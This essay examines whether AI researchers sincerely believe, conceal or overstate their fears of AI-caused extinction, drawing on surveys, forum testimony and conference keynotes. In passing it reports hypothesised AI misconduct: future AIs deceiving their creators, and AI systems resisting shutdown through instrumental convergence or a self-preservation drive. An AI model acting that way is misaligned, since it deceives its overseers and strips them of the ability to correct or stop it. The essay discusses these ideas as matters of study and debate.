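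Huang's example of a mistake was a prediction by a famous computer scientist, whom he didn't name, that AI would wipe out the job of radiologist. A decade later, Huang said, AI is everywhere in radiology and hospitals want more radiologists than before. That is a fair reason to be wary of the scientist's forecasts about jobs, but it has much less bearing on claims about extinction and none on whether the scientist meant what he said.

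Some evidence also suggests that the fear is real. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could do serious harm. Staff would be unlikely to take time off just to support a marketing campaign. When Axios's writers questioned AI leaders in private, the leaders named much the same danger that several of them had warned about in an open letter.

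Many of those who warn about AI were worried before there was much to sell. Seymour, who calls the warnings a sales pitch, notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. This counts against the idea that executives invented the fear in 2023 to deflect the AI Act. It doesn't rule out self-interest, since founders who raise money by promising to build AI safely then have a reason to keep believing it is dangerous. Some who warn have also given up or risked money, as Coxon did by resigning and Kokotajlo did by putting his OpenAI equity at risk.

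The critics have interests too. Huang sells the chips on which companies train AI, LeCun has founded an AI company, and Ng says he strongly favours open-source software. If having a stake showed that people were insincere, it would discredit both sides. The commercial argument is also mostly about companies and the executives who speak for them. It could apply to staff who own shares, but a university researcher who gives a high estimate of the risk gains nothing from Anthropic's stock price.

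### Rewards inside the safety community

A university researcher might still want the respect of other people who study AI risk, or a grant from one of the foundations that support them. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told a forum user who had complained of this kind of pressure that he too had felt "what feels like social pressure to have particular beliefs", and gave high estimates of existential risk from AI as an example. He said his biggest worry about his own views was that they might be very different if he had landed in a different social circle.

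MacAskill thinks this happens because it is very hard for a group to work out what is true while also trying to change the world, not because anyone is greedy. To someone who believes the end is near, a colleague who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful", because the colleague is spreading misinformation. In local groups, organisers who want their group to succeed are tempted to value new AI safety researchers over people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions, because the new researchers are much easier to count.

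His testimony is mainly evidence of how a sincere belief can go wrong. A newcomer who hears high estimates from everyone she admires will probably raise her own and mean it. Ng describes a version of this in which people make a mild statement about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about policies.

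Pessimism can also be comfortable. Violet Hour, writing on an effective altruism forum, points out that good news about AI might make people think their projects were less worthwhile, and their community less effective, than they had supposed. This is the counterpart of the discomfort Bengio described in people who build AI. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism from within the community. It objects to scaring people as a long-running strategy and suggests that the danger is probably "not as dire as it always seems". If 2028 arrives with more signs of danger but no disaster, the writer wants readers to consider that their own emotions need attention before AI strategy does.

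There is less evidence about funding pressure. In another comment, MacAskill told a critic he was sorry that people had discouraged them from publishing a paper and that they had had to worry about funding because of it. He then offered to fund or encourage critical work on effective altruism. The episode supports the claim that some people in the movement fear for their grants if they dissent, but it concerns the movement's wider ideas more than AI forecasts, and a prominent member responded by inviting more dissent.

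Researchers could also deliberately overstate their concern. A researcher who believes the risk is 10%, but expects policymakers to halve any estimate she gives them, might say 20% so that they end up at 10%. She would probably regard this as good communication. Nobody has shown how often this happens, and the testimony from inside the community is mainly about pressure on what people believe.

Selection could explain much of the concern among safety researchers, even without social pressure. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine learning researchers, 200 are seriously worried about catastrophe. A quarter of the worried ones move into safety research, as does one in 80 of the rest. The new safety field has 50 worried members and 10 unworried ones, so 83% of it is worried, compared with 20% of the original group, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. People who studied the arguments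 and found them weak mostly went back to other work and have little reason to write about the subject.

Even so, MacAskill says that the core researchers are often more uncertain and hold more varied opinions than "the vibe" suggests. Most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, were "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI at the time. Survey evidence also suggests that safety researchers overestimate their colleagues' pessimism. If so, some newcomers are adjusting their views to match a consensus gloomier than the real one, much as the men at Princeton adjusted their views on drinking.

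### The wrong nightmares

Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* summarises what Alex Reisner of The Atlantic found at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, in San Diego in December 2025. Reisner wrote that many developers were thinking about tangible problems, while "imagined ones" dominated public conversations about AI, including those among the most prominent developers. His example was Bengio, who worried that future AIs might deceive their creators or help powerful people sway public opinion. Reisner noted that Bengio didn't mention the fake videos already affecting public debate and had little to say about chatbots and mental health. Bengio expected the catastrophic harms to come in "three to 10 or 20 years".

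The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued much the same in her NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?* According to her abstract, optimists and pessimists both treat human-level AI or superintelligence as the pivotal moment. She thinks AI that is merely good enough can cause chaos long before that, because it makes difficult things easy. Society relies on difficulty as proof of effort, accuracy and sincerity, among other things, and AI can already fake that proof. When an audience member objected that researchers already knew about the immediate risks she had raised, such as chatbot addiction, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

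At least for 2025, the conference programme counts against the claim that such events favour extinction warnings. NeurIPS (2025) announced six invited talks and billed none of them as a warning of extinction. Richard Sutton spoke about agents that keep learning, Yejin Choi about the uneven abilities of current models, Melanie Mitchell about how to test them, Kyunghyun Cho about choosing research problems and Andrew Saxe about the mathematics of learning. The sixth speaker, Tufekci, warned researchers about the harms they were supposedly ignoring. Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) put her audience at nearly 10,000. Invited talks don't reveal what researchers discuss informally, and her complaint may have been right about those conversations.

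Two months earlier, Nicholas Carlini had given a keynote at the Conference on Language Models about both present and future harms. The extended version, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), asks whether researchers should be building these models at all, given those harms. Tufekci's alternative is also severe. She blames the upheaval that followed the printing press for religious wars that, she says, killed a larger share of people than all the major wars and pandemics since. Someone who agreed with her could expect a catastrophe without believing in superintelligence.

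The press is a more likely source of exaggeration. After Coxon resigned, the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed him about whether humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the constant attention to such scenarios has made matters worse. He credits Coxon with revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but accuses the media of failing to separate what Coxon could know from his speculation. Huang similarly complained that his own side lacked airtime: "unless you're extreme, nobody cares what you say".

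If journalists pick the most alarming speakers, the audience will overestimate how many researchers are worried, even if everyone quoted is sincere and nobody hides their views. The opposite error occurs in a department where a few loud doubters make concern seem rarer than it is.

### One researcher, two audiences

The same researcher can face pressure to understate her concern in one setting and overstate it in another. Lena, a hypothetical researcher, privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 8%. On Monday she gives a talk to a machine learning department where most people regard the subject as science fiction and where she hopes to find a collaborator. When asked for a number, she says "one or two per cent". On Thursday she speaks at a safety workshop, with a grantmaker in the front row, and says "at least 20" after the two previous speakers said 40% and 70%.

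Each audience then comes away with a false belief about what other researchers think. The department concludes that even safety researchers aren't very worried, while the workshop takes one more high estimate as further evidence of a consensus. A critic who attended on Thursday could reasonably accuse her of exaggerating, and Soares, had he been there on Monday, could just as reasonably have called her timid.

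Lena could leave the same two impressions without saying anything she doesn't believe. She might give the department her 1% estimate for extinction within ten years and give the workshop her 20% estimate for any AI catastrophe this century. Only someone who had written down the exact questions would know that the two numbers didn't conflict.

Even if she shades her answers, whether she counts as overstating her concern depends on the cutoff above which a survey classes someone as worried. With a cutoff of 5%, she is worried in private, hides it on Monday and admits it on Thursday. With a cutoff of 10%, she isn't worried in private, says so on Monday and feigns worry on Thursday.

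## The view that most researchers say what they think

The figures that people most often cite as a sign that researchers keep their fears to themselves also use a 10% cutoff. They come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, where Katja Grace has led surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

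Few researchers were saying anything like that in public. AI Impacts had working email addresses for about 18,500 researchers, and 38% of them would be roughly 7,000 people, while the extinction statement of May 2023 had hundreds of signatures. Some people who worry about AI had already noticed a similar contrast after the 2022 survey, in which 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. They argued that if half of a profession thinks its work has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, people at its conferences and on social media should sound far more alarmed.

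Not everyone who sees a mismatch attributes it to dishonesty. Researchers may assume that future AI will resemble the systems they know, or think of extinction too abstractly to be moved by it. The comparison is also imprecise, because most researchers have never had a reason to announce a probability, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still dislike the wording of a particular statement. More have taken a public position since then. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that over 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI. But nobody has counted how many of the survey respondents who gave 10% have said so under their own names.

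People who think researchers are mostly candid have a simpler answer to the puzzle, which is that many respondents had no 10% to hide.

### A number made up on request

Many machine learning researchers distrust abstract arguments about systems that nobody has built. Such a researcher, answering a survey question about the probability that AI will cause extinction, may type 10 because the form requires a number and 0 seems arrogant. He had no estimate before the survey and forgets this one within a week. He doesn't consider extinction when he plans his research or talks to a journalist. Like Ross and Wang's student drinker, he has no settled view, so he isn't hiding one when he stays silent in public.

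If this is right, his answer should depend heavily on the wording of the question. AI Impacts used four versions. Everyone got the one in the first row of the table, where they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each person then got one of the other three at random.

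| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of such machines is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, from any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

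Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answers in the third row should be no higher than those in the second, but they are slightly higher. The difference of four percentage points could easily be chance, and the medians exaggerate it. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them say 10% or above. The time limit in the last row did lower the answers, as it should have. Across the four versions, the numbers seem rough but not random.

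The questions about timing gave much worse results. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Even for tasks alone, the date depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. If they had thought hard about the subject, their answers would probably have depended less on the phrasing.

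Only 10.3% of the survey's respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports separately on respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning they had at most discussed it a few times. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis".

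A rough number can still express a real attitude. AI Impacts points out that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than the rest, so reflection doesn't seem to make the worry go away. But Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Nobody knows whether AI researchers would react the same way.

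It seems that many respondents can't rule out extinction but don't have a particular probability in mind. That would explain why they don't quote 10%, but it doesn't fully explain why they seldom say they can't rule extinction out.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher who tells a reporter that AI will probably turn out well may therefore be honestly summarizing a view that includes a 10% chance of disaster. When AI Impacts asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers who believe that have a sincere reason to sound reassuring in public.

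The respondents also wanted fairly moderate policies. Seventy per cent thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did. But when asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% chose a faster pace. Stuart Russell worries that advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. Just over half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. These opinions are roughly what one would have guessed from the field's public behaviour in 2023. So if researchers were hiding something, it was mainly their probability estimates, which were also the answers they had thought about least.

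These opinions may have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The 2023 question was different, asking about the best speed for humanity's future, so the rise from 35% isn't a measured trend. But the new result is a reason not to assume that the 2023 answers still describe researchers' opinions in late 2026.

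### What worries them most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Of the more than 4,000 respondents to the full survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

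The low figure depends partly on how the answers were categorised. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI won't follow human values or stay under human control, was a separate category and drew 4.0%. "Advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" together drew another 4.6%. If all of these count as worry about dangerous advanced AI, the share rises to at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could go into up to three categories. Some of the 10.6% who feared malicious use may also have been thinking of something catastrophic, such as an engineered virus. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she did most of the sorting by hand and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. She adds that many people who wrote about misuse didn't specify who would misuse AI or how.

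Even 12% is far below 38%, but the two surveys asked about different things, and the same person can truthfully contribute to both results. Imagine a researcher, Tomas, who gives a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, probably not before the 2050s. He is also almost certain that fake videos will damage the next election in his country. AI Impacts would count him among the 38%, but when the London team asks what worries him most, he writes about fake videos. Suppose 38 researchers in a department of 100 give extinction the same 10% chance, and only three of them worry about it most. If everyone answers honestly, the result will be 38% in the AI Impacts survey and 3% in the London one.

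The AI Impacts survey produced a similar result. Respondents also rated how much concern eleven worrying scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked in the lower half. Yet the same respondents gave extinction a median probability of 5% or 10%, so it is hard to read the London result as a refutation of the AI Impacts survey.

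Tomas will seem strange to someone who thinks in terms of expected harm. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to 800 million deaths, far more than any fake video would cause. He may not really believe his 10%, as sceptics about these numbers suspect. But he could believe it and still worry more about fake videos, because people don't usually worry in proportion to expected harm. Many smokers worry more about an unpaid bill than about cancer. The question was also about what worries the respondent, and a researcher might reasonably name the problem her own work contributes to, or the one she thinks others neglect.

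Respondents' answers also fit their other beliefs, as one would expect if they were saying what they thought. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Among those who said it was, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who said it wasn't. The second group was much more likely to name hype. According to Karanam, the share naming existential risk was also about the same in universities and companies, so there is no sign that company researchers held the worry more often but revealed it only in anonymous surveys. However, so few people named it that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

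O'Donovan and colleagues go further and say that the results offer a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. Whether they do depends on what people had been claiming. The results are strong evidence against the claim that extinction is most researchers' chief concern, but they don't show how many researchers think extinction is unlikely, because the survey didn't include that question. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Luye Bao and colleagues, who found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. An open question that allows only one worry will miss most of what people with these mixed views think.

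### Arguments that researchers haven't met

Researchers may also be quiet about catastrophic risk because they know little about the arguments for it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but few knew the basic vocabulary of AI safety.

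Field's main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same sub-goals, because those sub-goals are useful for almost any purpose. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to resist. The argument matters because it suggests that an AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a dangerous goal. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. His detailed results are a little less stark, with 21% saying they knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% saying they had either never heard of it or heard only the name.

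The experts who knew such terms were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, those sceptics are sincere, like the colleagues Bengio described who hadn't read about the risks.

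The evidence for that inference is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Field tested whether reading matters by giving each participant one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed participants' opinions. One short passage is a poor substitute for years of reading, but unfamiliarity would be a more convincing explanation if the passages had changed people's opinions even slightly. Half of the experts already agreed that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation, although most didn't know the term for the argument behind it.

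The 78% is also weaker evidence of alarm than it seems. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as a civil engineer can think that engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing and also that newspapers exaggerate how often it happens. An expert who holds both views and tells a colleague that talk of catastrophe is overblown is saying what he thinks, even though he counts among the 78%.

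### Who answers, and who doesn't

All of these percentages describe only the people who chose to answer, and AI Impacts got replies from 15% of the researchers it reached. The share of the field that would give extinction a 10% chance could be as low as about 6% (0.15 × 38%) if none of the nonrespondents would, or as high as about 91% if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone doesn't rule them out, so trusting the survey requires other evidence.

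Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience nearly the same question. The median answer before the event began was about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience weren't AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are clearly not a random sample.

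AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of worried researchers. Its invitation described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", and it paid participants $50 each. Critics mostly suspect that unconcerned researchers stayed away regardless. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued this within hours of the results appearing on an effective altruism forum. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one such case, Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.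 Neither man was hiding his opinion. Dietterich's is missing from the survey data because he declined to take part, but he gave it to a national magazine.

By AI Impacts' count, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. Some of the 492 may have been people like Dietterich. If all of them were unworried, including them would reduce the 38% to about 32%. Others like him may have recognised the survey from previous years and never opened it. A more pessimistic assumption is that researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If *p* is their true share of the field, then 2*p* / (1 + *p*) = 0.38, which makes *p* about 23%, much lower than 38% but still almost a quarter of the field.

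Researchers can also ignore a survey for reasons unrelated to risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer strangers' emails asking her to do more work. She suspected, correctly, that junior people were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. But seniority had little effect on how respondents rated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents were also less likely than non-respondents to work in industry, which matters more for preference falsification because industry employers may restrict what their researchers say.

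The best defence in the AI Impacts FAQ is that respondents who had given the subject little thought also gave a median of 5%. They had no strong reason to seek out a survey on AI risk, so it is unlikely that committed worriers produced the headline figure. The finding doesn't address missing sceptics, because removing enthusiasts from a sample doesn't add people like Dietterich to it. Also, if people who have barely considered extinction give the same number as everyone else, the sample looks more representative, but the number looks less like something they believed before they saw the question.

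The other surveys are no better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from 4.3% of the authors they invited (4,260 of 99,516). They offered no payment and acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Field estimates a response rate of 10%, and most of his safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge to which he belonged. AI Impacts and the London team have criticised each other's methods, both with some justification. A 2019 survey by a different group, with a response rate of about 20%, found a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

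The survey wave that AI Impacts ran in 2024 might help settle some of this. Its results were still "coming soon" according to an AI Impacts FAQ written around October 2025, when the 2023 results appeared in a journal.

### Counting opinions without asking for them

Even a perfect anonymous survey couldn't show whether researchers falsify their views, because it would measure only what they think privately. Someone would also have to check what the same researchers have said in talks, interviews and posts. Differences in tone would make the two hard to compare. Coxon wrote, in a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, that senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". A researcher who writes 10% in a survey and tells a newspaper that the risks "deserve serious attention" hasn't obviously said anything false.

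Respondents may also adjust their answers to anonymous surveys. AI Impacts emailed each person a private link and promised to anonymise the results, so respondents had to trust that nobody would connect their answers to their email addresses. An AI company employee who doubted this might have given the same cautious answer she gives in public, which would make the gap between public and private views look smaller than it was.

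Social scientists have a way round this, called a list experiment, in which no respondent ever reveals the sensitive opinion. It could work like this for AI researchers. The experimenters recruit 1,000 of them and split them at random into two groups of 500. Everyone in the control group sees four harmless statements:

- I reviewed at least one paper this month.
- Conferences accept too many papers.
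- I would rather work in a university than in a company.
- I used an AI system to write code this week.

Researchers in the control group see four statements and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The treatment group does the same with those four and a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." If a researcher in the treatment group answers "three", nobody can tell whether the fifth statement is one of the three, so she can answer honestly without risk.

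Because the groups are split at random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. Any difference comes from the fifth statement, which adds one to the count of each person who agrees with it. Suppose the control group averages 2.10 and the treatment group 2.45. The difference of 0.35 means that an estimated 35% of researchers hold the view. If a search of the public record finds that 20% have said so openly, the falsification gap is 35 − 20 = 15 points. The method would work equally well on researchers who exaggerate. If 45% had said so openly, the gap would be −10 points.

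The privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The true share could plausibly be from 23% to 47%, and the gap from 3 to 27 points even if the public record were complete. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points, but would measure only the answers they were willing to give.

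To reduce the margin to 5 points, the experimenters would need about 3,070 people in each group, or more than 6,100 in total. That is over twice the number who answered the 2023 survey. At a response rate of 15%, they would need to invite about 41,000 researchers.

The experimenters would also have to choose four harmless statements that few people would agree with entirely or reject entirely, because a worried researcher who agreed with all four would have to answer "five", which would reveal her worry. The fifth statement must not change how people respond to the others. A researcher who is annoyed to find extinction on a list about conferences and coding might stop counting properly.

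The surveys by AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues, and Field all asked about risk directly, so none of them can provide the figure that is 35% in this example.

A list experiment would also not settle the dispute over made-up numbers. It protects people who have a secret, but a researcher who has never thought about extinction must still decide on the spot whether the fifth statement applies to him. The experimenters could find out how common such researchers are by asking the same people the direct question twice, a few months apart. Those with a settled view should give about the same probability each time unless news has changed their minds, while those who make up a number will often give a different one the second time.

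## Whether machine learning researchers misjudge their peers

Prediction questions make the misperception gap much easier to measure than the falsification gap. In May and June 2022, a group based mainly at New York University asked such questions of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. ChatGPT came out five months later, so the answers predate the public reaction to it.

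*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals over the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that standard, so the survey reached roughly 5% of its target population.

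Respondents read 32 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, and the instructions told people with even a slight leaning to pick a weak answer. Respondents could also decline to take a side, which fewer than 20% did on any statement. Then they guessed what share of the target population would agree, weakly or otherwise, by picking one of five equal bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the guesses, Michael and colleagues counted each band as its midpoint, so a guess of 20–40% became 30%.

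| Statement, in brief | Average guess | Actually agreed | Misperception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of nuclear war | 37% | 36% | +1 |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% | −16 |
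| Future NLP research will be good for the world | 71% | 87% | −16 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | −6 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | +30 |

On average, language researchers did not underestimate their peers' concern about catastrophe. If many of them had been hiding their worry, and colleagues had mistaken their silence for a lack of concern, the average guess should have been well below 36%. They did underestimate the field's optimism. Nearly nine in ten expected NLP research to do good, but the average guess was about seven in ten. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be too prominent in public discussion, which is the opposite of what people who suspect hidden fear would expect.

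The method can detect misjudgments, since the average guess was wrong by more than 10 percentage points on 19 of the 32 statements. Respondents thought that nearly half the field believed in scaling (training ever larger models on more data), when only about a sixth did. They also guessed that 53% wanted NLP to draw more on sciences such as linguistics and psychology, when 82% did.

Although 67% of respondents agreed that most research published in their field is of dubious scientific value, the average guess was that 48% would agree. Hidden worry about catastrophic risk would have produced a similar pattern. Michael and colleagues suggest either that the critics tend not to voice this view in public, or that people who hear them wrongly assume they are unusual. Either could have happened with catastrophic risk too, but the survey gives no sign that it did.

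### A right average made of wrong guesses

Suppose that respondents had answered the prediction question about catastrophe like this (the shares are invented):

| Band chosen | Counted as | Share choosing it | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 30% | 9.0 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 20% | 10.0 |
| 60–80% | 70% | 15% | 10.5 |
| 80–100% | 90% | 5% | 4.5 |
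| | | **Total** | **37.0** |

The average guess is 37%, as in the real survey, although only 30% of respondents chose the band that contains the true figure of 36%. Another 30% think that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues take the possibility seriously. If people decide whether to speak based on their own guesses, those respondents will be as reluctant as they would be in a field that really was unconcerned. The 20% who think most of their colleagues agree with the statement will not reassure them unless the two groups discuss their guesses.

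Something like this did happen with regulation. On average, respondents guessed that 35% of their field wanted it, only six points below the actual share. But 31% of respondents chose the lowest band, so they thought hardly anyone wanted regulation when about two in five did.

In the preprint of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report how far off individual predictions were, though the figures cover all the statements together. They grouped respondents by how confident they said they were in their predictions. The 5% who called themselves completely confident did worst, missing by 20.9 points on average, while the "slightly confident" did best, missing by 18.5. The average miss in the invented example above is about 20 points, so a spread of guesses that wide would not have been unusual for this survey.

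Some of that error comes from the bands, because the midpoint is rarely the exact answer. Even a respondent who always chose the right band would have missed by about 5 points on average. But someone who ignored the statements and ticked 40–60% every time would have missed by only about 17 points, less than even the best group, assuming the preprint also measured error from midpoints. Individual researchers apparently knew very little about what their colleagues thought, and those who felt sure knew no more than the rest.

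The bands also make the match between 37% and 36% look more exact than it is. If everyone who chose a band meant the bottom of it, the average guess would have been 27%, and if everyone meant the top, 47%. Neither is likely, but an error of a few points in either direction would be easy to miss. The 36% also has a margin of error of about five points, even if the 327 were a random sample. The survey can therefore rule out a large misperception gap among its respondents, but not a small one.

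### The pull towards 50%

People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, so they underestimate support for popular views and overestimate support for unpopular ones. Michael and colleagues give this as a possible reason for many of their results.

As a rough check, a straight line can be fitted to all 32 pairs of published figures. The average guess rises by only about 4.4 points for every 10-point rise in true agreement, and the line predicts a guess of about 64% for a view that 87% of people hold. Respondents guessed 71% for the statement that NLP's future effects will be good, so they recognised the field's optimism rather better than they did other popular views. The 16-point gap is poor evidence that pessimists dominate the discussion, because respondents would probably have underestimated such a large majority whatever it believed.

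For a view that 36% hold, the line predicts an average guess of about 41%, and respondents guessed 37%. The average may therefore be accurate only because two errors cancel out, with uncertainty pushing the guesses up and something else, perhaps worried colleagues keeping quiet, pushing them down by about four points. But the average guesses typically fall about seven points from the line, so a difference of four could easily be noise. One could argue that the survey conceals some pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe, but the amount would be small.

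Michael and colleagues mention a rule for inferring who is right from the gaps between predicted and actual opinion. The rule, proposed by Dražen Prelec and others, picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. It works for certain quiz questions because those who know a surprising fact usually also know that most people will get it wrong, so the right answer gets more votes than the group as a whole expects. The rule is almost no help on catastrophe, where the two numbers are one point apart. On scaling, it would have clearly favored the doubters' answer, but by the time the paper appeared in 2023, larger training sets and some new techniques had already brought further gains. Michael and colleagues say the rule has had mixed results with forecasts, and they don't treat a surprisingly popular answer as a true one.

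### What the 36% agreed to

The statement about catastrophe drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Its vaguest word is "plausible", which one person may take to mean possible and another to mean likely, so a researcher who puts the chance at 1% could honestly agree or disagree. The survey had no question asking for a probability, and it didn't mention extinction.

Respondents also imagined different catastrophes. Some found the idea ridiculous because nobody would hand an AI the "big red button". Others thought an AI supplying one minor warning signal could set off a war if relations between countries were tense enough. Some objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the use. Others said they would have agreed if the comparison had been to something less terrible than all-out nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think 36% understates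 how many were seriously concerned about AI's harms.

Nearly a quarter of all respondents (23%) agreed that a catastrophe was plausible but still expected NLP's future effects to be good. The share who agreed was 32% among those who expected good effects and 60% among those who didn't.

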